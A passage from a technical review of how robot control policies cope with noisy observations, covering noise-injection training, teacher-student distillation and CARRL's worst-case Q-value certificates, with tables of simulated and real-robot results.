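3. The student learns to reproduce the recorded actions from the noisy observations. This is *behaviour cloning*.
4. The student controls the simulated robot while the simulator records what the teacher would have done in each situation. The student then trains again on the old and new data. This step has the name *DAgger*, short for dataset aggregation.

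The last step is necessary because the student's mistakes lead to situations that the teacher never enters. In simulated peg insertion, this step raised the success rate by 8 percentage points at a position error of 5 mm and by 18 points at 10 mm.

If training minimises the squared difference between the student's actions and the teacher's, the best student takes the average of the teacher's actions over all true states that fit the observation o:

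$$\pi_{\text{student}}(o)=\mathbb{E}\big[a_{\text{teacher}}\mid o\big]$$

That average can be a bad action. Suppose a sensor reading is consistent with two possible positions of a pedestrian, and the teacher turns 30 degrees left for one and 30 degrees right for the other. The student averages the two turns and drives straight ahead.

### Policies trained without noise and tested with it

Early evidence came from *PointGoal navigation*, a simulated task in which a robot starts in an unfamiliar building and has to reach a point such as "5 metres north, 3 metres west". The best policies succeeded in 99.6% of runs with clean camera images, exact motor control and a simulated sensor that reported their exact position and heading. The 2020 Habitat Challenge, a yearly competition, added noise to the camera and motors and removed the position sensor. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Visual Odometry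 Techniques for Embodied PointGoal Navigation* (Zhao, Agrawal and colleagues, 2021) reports that the same policies then succeeded in 0.3% of runs. *Is Mapping Necessary for Realistic PointGoal Navigation?* (2022) reports a success rate of about 5% for the first attempts to reuse the earlier methods.

The challenge also changed collision handling, the robot's size and its camera, according to *Retrospectives on the Embodied AI Workshop* (2022), so these figures do not measure the effect of observation noise alone. The loss of the position sensor was probably the hardest change for policies prepared for the new conditions, because an agent with exact positions could still reach 99% success under all the other changes.

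Zhao and colleagues replaced the position sensor with a separate network that compared two successive noisy camera images, estimated how far the robot had moved and turned, and updated the direction to the goal. They did not retrain the navigation policy, which had trained with exact positions. Success rose to 71.7%, compared with 64.5% for the best earlier method. The estimator needed only a few million images, while navigation policies typically train on more than a billion. *Integrating Egocentric Localization for More Realistic Point-Goal Navigation Agents* (2020), which describes the challenge's runner-up, found that separating position estimation from navigation also let a policy transfer from exact to noisy motors. The organisers later considered the noisy task solved and discontinued it.

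In *Bi-directional Domain Adaptation for Sim2Real Transfer of Embodied Navigation Agents*, Truong, Chernova and Batra (2021) isolated the effect of camera noise in a robot that always received its exact position. They trained a policy on clean images from scanned buildings and tested it in a virtual copy of a real laboratory, with 150 runs per condition. To counter the noise, they tried adding a second network that converts noisy images into clean-looking ones before the policy receives them. Separately, they tried training the policy for a million more steps in the scanned buildings, with the test's camera and motor noise added.

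| Test condition | Clean-trained policy | With the image converter | After further training with noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 100% | 100% | 97–100% |
| Gaussian camera noise | 10% | 100% | 99% |
| Speckle camera noise | 11% | 100% | 99% |
| Poisson camera noise | 7% | 68% | 100% |
| Motor noise only | 71–93% | 79–95% | 99–100% |

Each row with camera noise also includes noise in the depth readings. A person would barely notice some of these image changes, yet they reduced performance far more than the motor noise did.

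Policies trained from the start with camera and motor noise also did badly when the test images were clean. Evidently, an image network trained only on grainy images can depend on the grain. Policies trained first without noise and then with it did not have this problem, which suggests that training should include both clean and noisy observations. All of these results come from one simulator, which Truong and colleagues used as a stand-in for the real laboratory.

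OpenAI ran a comparable test on a physical robot. In *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation* (2018), a robot hand turns a block to one target orientation after another. A trial ends when the hand drops the block, spends 80 seconds on one target or completes 50 targets. OpenAI trained one policy in simulation with a full set of random variations and another with all of them except observation noise, then ran each policy ten times on the robot.

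With a motion-capture system accurate to about 0.02 mm, the median was 13 targets for the noise-trained policy and 8.5 for the policy trained without observation noise. With ordinary cameras, the medians were 11.5 and 3.5. In a more careful comparison, which pairs randomly chosen trials from the published scores of each policy, the noise-trained policy has the higher score 54% of the time with motion capture (counting ties as half) and 74% with cameras. Noise training therefore made almost no measurable difference with the excellent sensor and probably made a substantial difference with the poor one. Even the camera result is somewhat uncertain after ten trials, because a difference at least this large would appear in about 8% of such experiments if noise training had no effect.

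Other parts of the simulation mattered more on that robot. With motion capture, the median fell from 13 to 2 when OpenAI left out random variation in physical properties such as friction and mass.

### Constant position errors in assembly

Chang and colleagues examine an error that stays the same throughout a run, unlike the errors in these navigation and block-turning tests. Their robot arm has to insert a peg into a hole with 0.114 mm of clearance, mesh a gear and thread a nut. At the start of each run, the simulator draws a random error and adds it to the reported position of the hole, gear or bolt. The error has the same standard deviation σ in each of the three directions, so at σ = 5 mm the reported position is typically about 8 mm from the true one.

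The error affects the robot's commands as well as its observations, because the software measures each movement from the hole's reported position. If that position is 5 mm to the right of the true one, a peg 5 mm to the right of the hole appears aligned in the robot's readings, and a command to move straight to the hole leaves the peg there. The arm's own readings can't reveal the error before the peg touches something.

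The standard policy for these tasks was trained with a small error, σ = 1 mm. Chang and colleagues retrained it with σ = 5 mm. They also trained a teacher that receives the error, and a student that learns from the teacher and has two cameras and a detailed force sensor. The table gives simulated success rates with no error and with σ = 5 mm.

| Policy | Peg: 0 / 5 mm | Gear: 0 / 5 mm | Nut: 0 / 5 mm |
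|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, trained at 1 mm | 99% / 32% | 99% / 50% | 97% / 60% |
| Retrained at 5 mm | 84% / 30% | 95% / 78% | 90% / 73% |
| Teacher, which receives the error | 99% / 99% | 99% / 98% | 99% / 99% |
| Student with cameras | 98% / 97% | 99% / 98% | 99% / 97% |

Stronger noise in training helped with the gear and the nut but not with the peg. Chang and colleagues attribute this to errors that the policy cannot observe, which can make the same action earn different rewards in situations that look identical, so the policy has trouble learning which actions are good. Adding 50% more training, with σ varying between 0 and 5 mm, raised the peg result only from 32% to 40%.

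The student's cameras explain only part of its success. Chang and colleagues also trained the same student on demonstrations from the standard policy acting under noise. Those demonstrations contain no correction for the error, and the student inserted the peg in only 32% of runs at 5 mm. It succeeded in 89% when trained on the teacher's demonstrations, before the DAgger step.

They also trained a student without the teacher. They recorded the standard policy running with exact positions, then shifted the recorded positions and commands by an artificial error. The images needed no change because the real objects had not moved. A student trained on these altered records succeeded in 96% of runs. This method works because the effect of a sideways shift on the commands is known exactly. An error in the reported angle would need a different correction.

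On a real Franka arm, the student succeeded in 83.3% of 90 trials at σ = 5 mm, and the comparison policy succeeded in 34.4%. The comparison policy was the standard policy retrained with 5 mm noise. It had no cameras and did not receive the error as an input. The 49-point difference therefore measures the combined value of cameras and better demonstrations, and it does not compare noise training with clean training. Because software added the position error, the trials show how a physical robot responds to a known error, but not how often its own sensors would make such an error.

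In the simulated peg task, Chang and colleagues also trained a network to estimate the position error from the cameras and used its estimate to correct the standard policy's readings and commands. The correction reduced the average error from 8.3 to 1.0 mm and raised success from 32% to 98% without changing the policy. As in the navigation challenge, a policy trained with accurate positions performed much better when given better position estimates. The researchers have not tried the correction on the real arm or on the other two tasks.

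### Noise of another type or size

A policy is more useful if its robustness extends beyond the noise it trained with, since nobody knows the real errors exactly. Performance usually declines gradually as noise of the same kind increases beyond the training level. Success of Chang and colleagues' student policy at the simulated peg task fell from 97% at 5 mm, the largest σ in training, to 89% at 10 mm and 56% at 20 mm. OpenAI's hand also worked on real images, where its position estimates were off by about 9 mm and 5 degrees, more than the noise it trained with.

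A policy trained with random noise copes less well with a constant offset than with more random noise. Pei and colleagues measured this in simulation with a robot hand that puts the cap on a marker pen. Their policy, trained with 1 cm of random noise, scored 1,280 points in the standard test. It scored 964 with 3 cm of random noise, and 671, about half the original score, with the usual noise plus a constant 3 cm offset. A policy with no camera scored 338, so even the offset observations helped in this task, unlike in the syringe task.

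The difference fits how they trained the policy. They redrew the position errors at every step, so the policy never trained on an error that persisted through a run. They didn't train a policy without observation noise, so the experiment doesn't measure how much of the tolerance came from noise injection. On the real hand, with a single camera, the policies completed 15 to 17 of 20 assemblies, depending on the task. Replaying successful simulated movements without feedback succeeded at most twice in 20 attempts. Feedback from an imperfect camera was clearly better than none, but this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of noise training either.

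The boat handled an unfamiliar type of noise well. Batista and colleagues ran 15 simulated and 15 real trials in each of 14 conditions. In three, they randomly shifted the target's position in the camera image by up to 5, 25 or 50 pixels, drawing a new shift twice a second. The largest shift was about ten times the error they had observed in practice. The boat passed within 15 cm of the target in all of these trials, in simulation and on the water, though it turned slightly more on the way.

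This task tolerates observation errors better than assembly does. A heavy boat responds slowly, so brief errors in opposite directions partly cancel. A shift of a given number of pixels also corresponds to a smaller distance on the water as the boat approaches its target. Batista and colleagues did not train a policy without observation noise, so a clean-trained policy might have done equally well. In these real trials, software generated the target detections and the noise, which allowed an exact comparison with the simulator. In a separate test with real camera detections, the boat collected 35 of 40 bottles by itself, and operators steered it to the other five after those bottles drifted out of the search area.

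The boat's performance suffered much more from an error in the simulated motors, which left out the real boat's limit on how fast thruster commands can change. A policy trained without this limit reached the target in 11 of 15 real trials, and in 9 of 15 when position readings also arrived a tenth of a second late. The same delay caused no failures for the policy trained with the limit. Adding more observation noise in training would be a poor use of effort on this boat.

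A camera-based policy can also tolerate one kind of error but be very sensitive to another. Replacing the dark table under the parts with a light one cut the success rate of Chang and colleagues' student at the peg task from 93% to 25%. Doubling the error in the camera's assumed position and angle, to 10 mm and 2 degrees, roughly halved its success with the gear. Without random changes to the images during training, its success at 5 mm fell to between 6% and 50%, depending on the task. On 70 pairs of parts with unfamiliar shapes, the student succeeded in only 5% of simulated trials, compared with 18% for the policy without cameras, because it misjudged where the new parts were.

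### The cost of noise training when sensors are good

Training with noise can make a policy worse when its observations are accurate. In simulation without observation error, retraining with 5 mm noise lowered success on the peg task from 99% to 84%, on the gear task by 4 points, and on the nut task by 8 points. One reason may be that the retrained policy had little practice with accurate readings. At σ = 5 mm, only about one training run in 500 has a total position error below 1 mm.

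The student lost almost no performance when there was no error, succeeding in 98% of trials at the peg task. Its training runs covered the whole range from σ = 0 to 5 mm, and its cameras let it tell good position readings from bad ones. A policy without that information has to use one compromise for both. On the real arm without added error, the student succeeded in 92% of trials and the retrained policy in 89%, a difference that could easily be due to chance with 90 trials each.

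Noise can also slow learning. Lian, Liu and Sun (2026), in *Knowledge-Guided Hierarchical Policy Learning for High-Precision Cylindrical Assembly under Tight Tolerances*, trained a robot to fit a 170 mm cylinder into a hole with a gap of 0.1 mm. They report success in simulation over successive stages of training at several noise levels, so each policy was apparently tested under the same noise it was learning from.

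| Standard deviation of the noise | Attempts 400–800 | Attempts 1,600–2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98% | 99% |
| 0.02 | 71% | 97% |
| 0.05 | 43% | 87% |
| 0.1 | 38% | 62% |
| 0.2 | 22% | 33% |

The smallest amount of noise had little effect on the final success rate, but the robot needed more than twice as many attempts as without noise to reach the same rate. At higher noise levels, the success rate stayed low. More training might have raised it, or the noise may have hidden information that the task requires. Lian and colleagues interpret the results as evidence of robustness, but they did not test a policy trained without noise on noisy observations, or one trained with noise on clean observations. The table therefore shows how hard the task is at each noise level, but not how much training with noise helps.

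The real robot completed all 20 assemblies, but only after 100 more rounds of training on the robot itself. Lian and colleagues list noisy sensors among the real-world conditions they have yet to study.

In OpenAI's work, training with all the random variations took about 100 years of simulated experience, compared with about 3 years without them. Observation noise accounted for little of the increase. When OpenAI removed only the observation noise, training was still much slower than in the plain simulator, and most of the extra time went into learning to cope with varied physics.

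### How much of the work memory does

Memory lets a policy combine noisy readings, so the performance of noise-trained policies can depend on whether they have it. On OpenAI's robot hand, a policy with memory reached a median of 13 targets, while two versions without memory reached 3 and 3.5. All three had trained with the same noise and other variations. In a simulator without those variations, networks with and without memory had learned equally well, so memory helped only when conditions varied.

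Besides filtering noise, the policy could use its memory of past movements to adapt to the object it was holding. After the policy had handled a simulated block for five seconds, the contents of its memory were enough to predict correctly in 80% of cases whether the block was larger or smaller than average. The robot trials used motion capture, which has very little noise, so adaptation to the physics probably explains most of the difference. OpenAI also ran the three policies at different times, and the robot may have changed between them.

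Pei and colleagues compared two kinds of memory in simulation and found that a recurrent network learned better than one that received the last eight steps, about half a second. The boat's policy had no memory, but it received the boat's speed, rate of turn and previous commands, so it did not have to infer them from past positions.

In the bachelor's thesis *Evaluating and Enhancing the Robustness of Proximal Policy Optimization to Test-Time Corruptions*, Rodić (2025) trained policies for simulated pole balancing and motorway driving with memory, with noisy observations, with both, and with neither. Among the pole-balancing policies trained without noise, the one with memory scored 229 points lower (out of a possible 500) than the one without when observations were exact, but 132 points higher at the highest noise level. In the driving task, the highest noise level reduced the score of the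 policy trained without memory or noise from about 30 to 10. Training with noise but without memory kept the score above 18, and adding memory improved it only slightly.

These results suggest that training with noise accounted for most of the improvement in the driving task, but they deserve little weight. The thesis gives two different values for the training noise and ranks the four variants inconsistently. All policies were also trained for the same short time, which may not have been enough for the networks with memory. In a larger navigation experiment, Xu, Jin and Shimada found a stronger interaction between training disturbances and memory. Noise and other disturbances in training helped the policy with two seconds of history and harmed the one without.

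Memory is useful only if past readings contain information about the error. The standard assembly policy has a recurrent network, but it still failed two out of three runs of the peg task at 5 mm. Chang and colleagues also trained a network to estimate the position error from the arm's recent readings and gave the estimate to a policy that could use it. That policy inserted the peg in 93% of simulated runs when given the true error, 30% when given the estimate, and 20% when given an estimate of zero. For the gear and the nut, it did no better with the estimate than with zero. The robot had to line up the parts before they touched, and until then its past readings were as misleading as the current one.

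## Choosing the safest action at run time for a policy trained without noise

The alternative to training with noise is to add a safety margin at test time. CARRL (Certified Adversarial Robustness for Deep Reinforcement Learning), the method behind the pedestrian study, keeps a network trained on clean observations and takes the action with the highest worst-case Q-value. Lütjens and colleagues introduced it in 2019, and Everett and colleagues added the certificate and further tests in 2020. "Adversarial" here means worst-case, whatever causes the error, and Everett told MIT News that the adversary may just be that "your sensors are not great".

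### How CARRL finds the worst case

CARRL works with a *deep Q-network*, which receives an observation and outputs one Q-value for each action. Normally the robot would take the action with the highest Q-value at the observed state. CARRL replaces that rule with four steps, which the robot repeats at every decision:

1. Draw a box around the observation o that contains every state within ε of it. Each input has its own ε.
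2. Work through the network layer by layer and bound the output of each unit over the whole box.
3. Combine these bounds into a lower bound, Q_l, on the Q-value of each action.
4. Take the action with the highest Q_l.

The second step is hard because of the network's *ReLU* units. Each unit computes a weighted sum z of its inputs and outputs z if it is positive and 0 otherwise. Suppose z ranges from l to u over the box. If the whole range is positive, the unit always outputs z, and if the whole range is negative, it always outputs 0. If the range includes zero, the unit is *undecided*. Finding the exact worst case means considering which undecided units output z and which output 0. That problem is NP-complete, so no known algorithm stays fast as networks grow.

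CARRL avoids the problem by enclosing each undecided unit between two parallel lines:

$$\frac{u}{u-l}\,z \;\le\; \text{ReLU}(z) \;\le\; \frac{u}{u-l}\,(z-l)$$

The upper line meets the ReLU at both ends of the range, and the lower line passes through the origin. The algorithm uses the lower line for units that raise an action's Q-value and the upper line for units that reduce it. The result is a function of the state that never exceeds the network's real Q-value in the box, and it is easy to minimise over the box because it is linear.

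The technique comes from Fast-Lin, a method for testing image classifiers. *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis* (2026) places such linear bounds among methods that trade speed against accuracy. The fastest method stores only a lower and an upper bound for each unit. Taylor models, which use polynomials, give tighter bounds but are slower. Storing only two numbers per unit loses information about how units vary together. For example, if two units both output the same distance, between 0.3 and 0.9, their difference is always zero, but the two ranges alone allow any difference from −0.6 to 0.6. Linear bounds keep track of the input that both units share.

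### An example with two actions

Suppose a pedestrian stands to the right of a robot's path, and the network's only input is the sideways distance s in metres. The network has one hidden unit, h = ReLU(0.5 − s), which is zero when the pedestrian is at least half a metre from the path. The robot can go straight or swerve to the left:

$$Q(s,\text{straight}) = 0.9 - 2h, \qquad Q(s,\text{swerve}) = 0.7 - 0.5h$$

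Swerving takes longer, so its value is lower when the path is clear, but that value depends less on where the pedestrian is. If the sensor reports 0.6 metres, h is zero and the Q-values are 0.9 for going straight and 0.7 for swerving, so under the ordinary rule the robot goes straight ahead.

With ε = 0.3, the true distance could be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.9 metres. The unit's input, 0.5 − s, then lies between l = −0.4 and u = 0.2, so the unit is undecided and both lines have a slope of 0.2/0.6 = 1/3. The unit reduces both Q-values, so the algorithm uses the upper line, h ≤ (0.9 − s)/3. This gives

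$$Q(s,\text{straight}) \ge 0.3 + \tfrac{2}{3}s, \qquad Q(s,\text{swerve}) \ge 0.55 + \tfrac{1}{6}s$$

Both bounds are lowest at s = 0.3, where they equal 0.5 for going straight and 0.6 for swerving, so CARRL swerves. With ε = 0.2, the lower bounds would be 0.7 and 0.65, and the robot would go straight. The choice changes at ε ≈ 0.23.

With many inputs, the linear function has a slope A_i for each input and a constant Γ. The lower bound then has a closed form:

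$$Q_l(o,a) = A\cdot o + \Gamma - \lVert \varepsilon\odot A\rVert_q$$

The first two terms are the linear function at the observed state, and the last is the most an error can subtract from it. The symbol ⊙ multiplies each slope by its own ε. For a box, q = 1 and the last term is the sum of ε_i|A_i|. For going straight, the formula gives 0.4 + 0.3 − 0.3 × 2/3 = 0.5, as before. The algorithm has to recompute A and Γ for each action at every step, because the undecided units change with the observation.

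The set of possible errors need not be a box. If the engineer limits the errors in the *p*-norm, the last term uses the *dual norm*, which is the *q*-norm with 1/p + 1/q = 1. For a box, p is infinite and q is 1. For a circle, both are 2. Suppose the slopes for a pedestrian's two coordinates are 0.5 and −0.3. A box of ±0.2 metres lowers the bound by 0.16, and a circle of radius 0.2 metres lowers it by about 0.12. The circle lowers it less because it excludes the corners of the box, where both coordinates have their largest error at once.

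### What the certificate bounds

Swapping the two lines gives an upper bound, Q_u, on each Q-value. Let s₀ be the unknown true state and a* the action with the highest Q-value there. The certificate for CARRL's chosen action a is

$$0 \;\le\; Q(s_0,a^{*}) - Q(s_0,a) \;\le\; \max_{a'} Q_u(o,a') - Q_l(o,a)$$

The inequality holds because the true state lies in the box. At that state, the best action's value cannot exceed the highest upper bound, and the chosen action's value cannot fall below its own lower bound. The robot can compute the right-hand side without knowing the true state.

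In the example, Q_u is 1.17 for going straight and 0.77 for swerving. The certificate guarantees that the value of swerving is at most 1.17 − 0.6 = 0.57 below that of the best action. The true difference is never more than 0.2. Part of the excess comes from the lower line, which allows negative values that a real ReLU can't output. With the exact maximum of 0.9 instead of 1.17, the certificate would be 0.3. The rest arises because the certificate compares the value of going straight when the pedestrian is far away with the value of swerving when the pedestrian is close, although the pedestrian can't be in both places at once.

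The bounds become looser as ε grows. In one pedestrian scene with a large ε, Everett and colleagues computed a lower bound of 0.16 on the Q-value of the sharpest right turn, while the lowest value they found by sampling was 0.3. For ε below 0.1, tighter bounds from linear programming, a slower method, led to the same action in more than 99% of steps. The looseness therefore rarely changed the action, which depends only on how the lower bounds rank, but it affects the certificate more because the certificate depends on the size of the bounds.

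The exact worst-case rule also never takes an action whose value at some state in the box is lower than another action's value at every state in the box. CARRL is guaranteed to choose the same action as the exact rule only if its bounds rank the actions in the same order as the exact minimum values.

### Tests in simulation

In the pedestrian tests, the other pedestrian walked straight to a goal at constant speed and never gave way. Everett and colleagues ran 100 trials with each of five random seeds for every setting. The position errors were either random, up to 50 cm in each coordinate, or adversarial, up to 23 cm and chosen to push the network towards its lowest-rated action.

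Collisions fell as ε increased, under both kinds of error. The reward rose until ε reached about 0.1 metres and dropped sharply beyond about 0.2. The 2019 paper already reports the drop at about 0.1 metres. At ε = 2 metres, the robot ran away from the pedestrian and never reached its goal, even with exact observations.

This excessive caution can arise because a large box contains states that were rare or absent in training, so the network's Q-values there may be wrong. Lütjens and colleagues add that even a robot with perfect Q-values could flee or stop, because with a large enough ε every action might lead to a collision. Roboticists call this the *freezing robot problem*.

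Drawing a larger circle around the pedestrian is a simpler way to allow for error. Everett and colleagues compared this with CARRL in two scenes and found that the larger circle was more cautious, giving lower Q-values than CARRL's bounds. They also tested a pedestrian that deliberately walked into the robot's path. Allowing for error in the pedestrian's position reduced these collisions too, because the robot kept its distance, but reward improved less than it did with sensor errors.

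The second task was to balance a pole on a cart for up to 200 steps. The results come from two versions of the work:

| Version | Observation error | Ordinary rule | CARRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | None | 200 | – |
| 2020 | Attack, up to 0.075 | 105 | 200 with ε = 0.1 |
| 2020 | Uniform noise, up to 0.5 | 145 | Partial recovery |
| 2019 | Uniform noise, up to 0.25 | 141 | 180 with ε = 0.05 |

The score under noise of 0.5 in the later version is slightly higher than the score under noise of 0.25 in the earlier one, so the two sets of results are not directly comparable. In the later version, an attack of 0.075, which shifts the pole's reported angle by at most 4.3 degrees, reduced performance more than random errors of up to 29 degrees.

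The third task was the video game Pong. The attack moved the image of the ball down by up to seven pixels, which made the undefended player put its paddle too low. There were few enough possible upward corrections that the defence could check them all without computing bounds, and it took the action with the best worst case. Over 50 games per setting, the score peaked when ε roughly matched the size of the attack. The defence was also given the object that the attack moved and the direction of the movement, which are rarely known for a real camera error.

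The calculation is fast enough for a robot, at least with small networks. On one desktop processor, a decision took 0.68 milliseconds in the cart task and 1.85 in the pedestrian task, compared with 0.24 and 0.30 without the bounds. The 2019 program needed about 20 milliseconds for the pedestrian task because it handled the 11 actions one after another. Fast-Lin's running time grows in proportion to the size of the network.

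The certificate covered every step of the cart test under attack, because ε was larger than the attack, but it covered very few steps in the tests with random noise. Lütjens and colleagues show a run in which the robot avoids the pedestrian with ε = 0.1, although the position noise reaches 0.4 metres. Both coordinates have errors below 0.1 in only one step out of 16. In the 2019 cart test, all four errors are within ε in one step out of 625. CARRL improved the results there, although the conditions of its guarantee were almost never met.

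### What the certificate leaves out

The certificate bounds the network's Q-values, and Everett and colleagues assume that training has made those values correct. To relax this assumption, they suggest widening the bounds by α on each side if every Q-value is within α of the correct one. This increases the certificate by 2α and leaves the choice of action unchanged. But nobody knows α for a trained network, and it is probably largest in the unfamiliar states that a large box includes.

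A Q-value also assumes that every later decision will be the best one for the true state, which a robot with noisy sensors cannot guarantee. For example, a robot may have to choose between a short route through a narrow gap between pedestrians and a longer route around them. The gap may have a high Q-value because a robot with exact observations could steer through it safely. CARRL accounts for the error in the current observation but not for later errors inside the gap, so it may choose the gap.

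If the Q-values are correct and every error stays within ε, the expected loss over the whole run, compared with the best policy with exact observations, is at most the sum of the certificates at each step. This bound is rarely useful. In the pedestrian task, the best and worst returns differ by 1.25, so over 100 steps the certificates would have to average less than 0.0125 for the bound to rule anything out. The certificate in the two-action example was 0.57.

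Even a small certificate gives little information about collisions. If the best action always gets the robot to its goal and the chosen action is worth 0.25 less, then, ignoring discounting, the robot could collide in 20% of runs, or it could never collide but fail to arrive in 25% of them. The certificate can also be zero when a collision is unavoidable, because all the actions are then equally bad.

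*Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation* (He, Huang and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on how well statements about a network's output predict collisions. The researchers trained seven navigation policies without observation error. For many states, they computed every action that a bounded observation error could produce, and recorded the share of states in which all those actions stayed within set safety margins.

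| Policy | States that passed | Runs with a collision |
|---|---|---|
| VIA, their own method | 99.1% | 1.7% |
| TD3, trained for reward alone | 98.4% | 15% |
| RCPO, trained with a limit on average cost | 97.4% | 4% |

VIA passed in the most states and collided least often. TD3 passed in more states than RCPO but collided almost four times as often. In runs that ended in a collision, 85% to 94% of states still passed, depending on the policy, so a few bad decisions can be enough to cause a collision.

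### How large ε should be

Everett and colleagues suggest setting ε to twice the sensor's standard deviation σ, which covers most single readings but very few whole runs. If the errors are Gaussian and independent, each has a 95.45% chance of staying within 2σ, so the chance that all 100 errors in a 100-reading run do is 0.9545^100, or about 1%. On average, between four and five of the 100 readings fall outside. To cover the whole run with 95% probability, ε must cover each reading with probability 0.95^(1/100), or 99.95%, which requires an ε of about 3.5σ.

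More noisy inputs and longer runs require a larger ε:

| Noisy inputs | Steps | Chance that all errors stay within 2σ | ε needed for 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 95% | 2.0σ |
| 1 | 100 | 1% | 3.5σ |
| 2 (a pedestrian's position) | 100 | 0.01% | 3.7σ |
| 4 (cart and pole) | 200 | Practically zero | 4.0σ |

In the pedestrian simulation, the reward dropped sharply once ε exceeded about 20 cm. An ε of 2σ stays within that limit if the sensor's standard deviation is at most 10 cm. Covering a 100-step run lowers that maximum to 5.5 cm. With a noisier sensor, the robot loses either the guarantee for the run or much of its performance.

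Real errors often persist from one reading to the next. If the error is a random offset that stays constant within each run, 2σ covers the whole run in 95% of cases, but in the other 5% the certificate fails at every step. Most sensors fall between this case and independent errors, so an engineer has to measure how long errors last as well as how large they are.

The certificate does not apply at a step where the error falls outside the box, but the robot does not necessarily fail there. In the experiments with random noise, a much smaller ε can work better. Uniform noise of up to 50 cm has a standard deviation of 29 cm, so the suggested rule would set ε to 58 cm, well into the range where the robot is too cautious. Lütjens and colleagues found that the best ε grew in proportion to the size of an attack but found no such relation for random noise. For ordinary sensors, then, engineers would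 do better to tune ε in simulation than to derive it from σ, but they should not then present the certificate as a guarantee for the run.

An *anytime-valid* statistical guarantee keeps its stated error probability however often someone checks it. *Anytime-Valid Certification of Robustness Margins for Safe Control via E-Values* (2026) applies this idea to a simulated robot that repeatedly certifies its safety margin while driving through a maze. The method does not carry over directly to CARRL, because the errors in that study displace the robot but leave its observations exact, and the controller corrects actions using a model of the robot's motion.

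### Comparisons with robust training

Neither Lütjens and colleagues nor Everett and colleagues compare CARRL with a policy trained to cope with observation errors. The closest comparison is in *Regret-based Defense in Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Belaire, Varakantham and colleagues, 2023), which tests CARRL on four simulated driving tasks against policies made robust during training. These policies include RADIAL, which is trained so that small observation errors rarely change its actions, and the paper's own RAD-DRN, which is trained to avoid actions whose reward could be much lower in a nearby state.

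For each method they trained a separate attacker that could slightly shift the reported position of a nearby vehicle on every second step. This test is harder than the original, in which the attack was designed as if the robot followed the ordinary rule. The table gives the average score without an attack and then with the trained attacker.

| Task | Undefended Q-network | CARRL | RADIAL | RAD-DRN |
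|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | 24.9 / 3.7 | 24.4 / 4.9 | 28.6 / 2.4 | 24.9 / 22.7 |
| Merging | 14.8 / 7.0 | 12.6 / 12.6 | 14.9 / 11.3 | 14.9 / 13.2 |
| Roundabout | 9.6 / 9.0 | 9.8 / 9.8 | 10.3 / 5.3 | 10.4 / 9.3 |
| Intersection | 9.9 / 1.3 | 8.0 / 7.5 | 10.0 / 2.4 | 10.0 / 10.0 |

Under attack, CARRL kept nearly all of its score in three of the four tasks, but on the highway it lost almost as much as the undefended network. It did better than RADIAL under attack in all four. Without an attack, it scored 15% lower than the undefended network when merging and 19% lower at the intersection. RAD-DRN did at least as well as the undefended network without an attack in every task, and did better than CARRL under attack in three. In the video game Bank Heist, CARRL scored 849 without an attack and 830 with one, while the undefended network fell from 1,325 to zero. CARRL's score without an attack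 was about a third lower than the undefended network's, which is a large loss if attacks are rare.

The highway scores varied widely between runs. A later paper by some of the same researchers, Belaire, Sinha and Varakantham (2024), *On Minimizing Adversarial Counterfactual Error in Adversarial RL*, reports identical CARRL scores but describes different attacks and a different error size, so at least one of the descriptions is probably wrong. Neither paper includes a policy trained with ordinary random noise.

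The corridor robot gives some indication of how such a comparison might turn out. Its clean-trained policy multiplies the reading by a gain of 1.2, and noise training lowers the gain to about 0.37. Suppose the robot instead used CARRL's rule to choose among finely spaced commands, with a penalty on the squared deviation. For a reading o, the true position lies between o − ε and o + ε, and the command that minimises the worst deviation aims at the middle of that range. That command is −1.2 × o, the same one the clean-trained policy would give. CARRL's margin would therefore not help here, while noise training cuts the variance by more than two thirds.

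The margin changes the action only when an error in one direction is worse than an error in the other, as when a pedestrian is close to one side of the path, or when some actions are less sensitive to error. Noise training should do better when random errors make the robot overcorrect. An engineer could use both by applying the worst-case rule, with a small ε, to a noise-trained Q-network.

### Later work

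CARRL's main successors do part of the worst-case calculation during training. *Belief-Enriched Pessimistic Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations* (2024) chooses the action with the best worst case, as CARRL does, but also applies this rule while the network learns its Q-values. A narrow gap then gets a lower value because the Q-values account for errors at later steps. The method also uses past observations and actions to rule out some possible true states, which reduces unnecessary caution. Its search for bad errors during training is approximate, so it lacks the proof that CARRL's bounds provide.

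*TCRL* (2026) keeps computed bounds but uses them in training. For each state, it bounds the actions that an observation error could cause, then uses these to bound the worst-case cost over the rest of the run. In *DRL-Based Robust Multi-Timescale Anti-Jamming Approaches under State Uncertainty*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) similarly train a network for radios that must avoid jamming, so that the best action's range of Q-values does not overlap with any other action's range. In their simulations, sensing errors within the chosen limit never changed the action. *Sparse Threats, Focused Defense* (2026) presents an unrelated training method for self-driving cars that is also called CARRL.

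*Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks* (2026) tested a way of adding robustness only at run time, for robots that plan paths around one another. The method, randomised smoothing, chooses an action by adding noise to the observation many times. It cut the success rate without attacks to about 65%. Policies trained for robustness and run without smoothing kept a high success rate and resisted attacks well. Smoothing works differently from CARRL, so the result does not show how CARRL would compare.

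No published work appears to test CARRL on a physical robot or compare it directly with a policy trained by noise injection. In 2019, Lütjens and colleagues listed robot hardware as future work, along with continuous actions such as a steering angle. CARRL cannot handle continuous actions because it compares a fixed list of actions. Another group, He and colleagues, ran their policy on a real wheeled robot, a Clearpath Jackal, but used the computed bounds only to assess the policy after training, not to choose the robot's actions.

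## Certificates for policies trained to be insensitive to noise

CARRL certifies one decision at a time, and adding up its certificates over a run rarely gives a useful bound. A second family of methods certifies the whole run at once. The policy trains with random noise added to its observations, and the robot keeps adding noise of the same size during deployment. *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Levine and Feizi, 2021) proves how much observation error such a policy tolerates.

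### Policy smoothing

At each step, the robot draws Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ for every number in the observation, adds it to the reading and passes the sum to the policy:

$$a_t = \pi(o_t+\delta_t), \qquad \delta_t \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I)$$

The deliberate noise usually reduces performance somewhat. But with it, a sensor error much smaller than σ barely changes the distribution of inputs the policy receives, whatever the network has learned.

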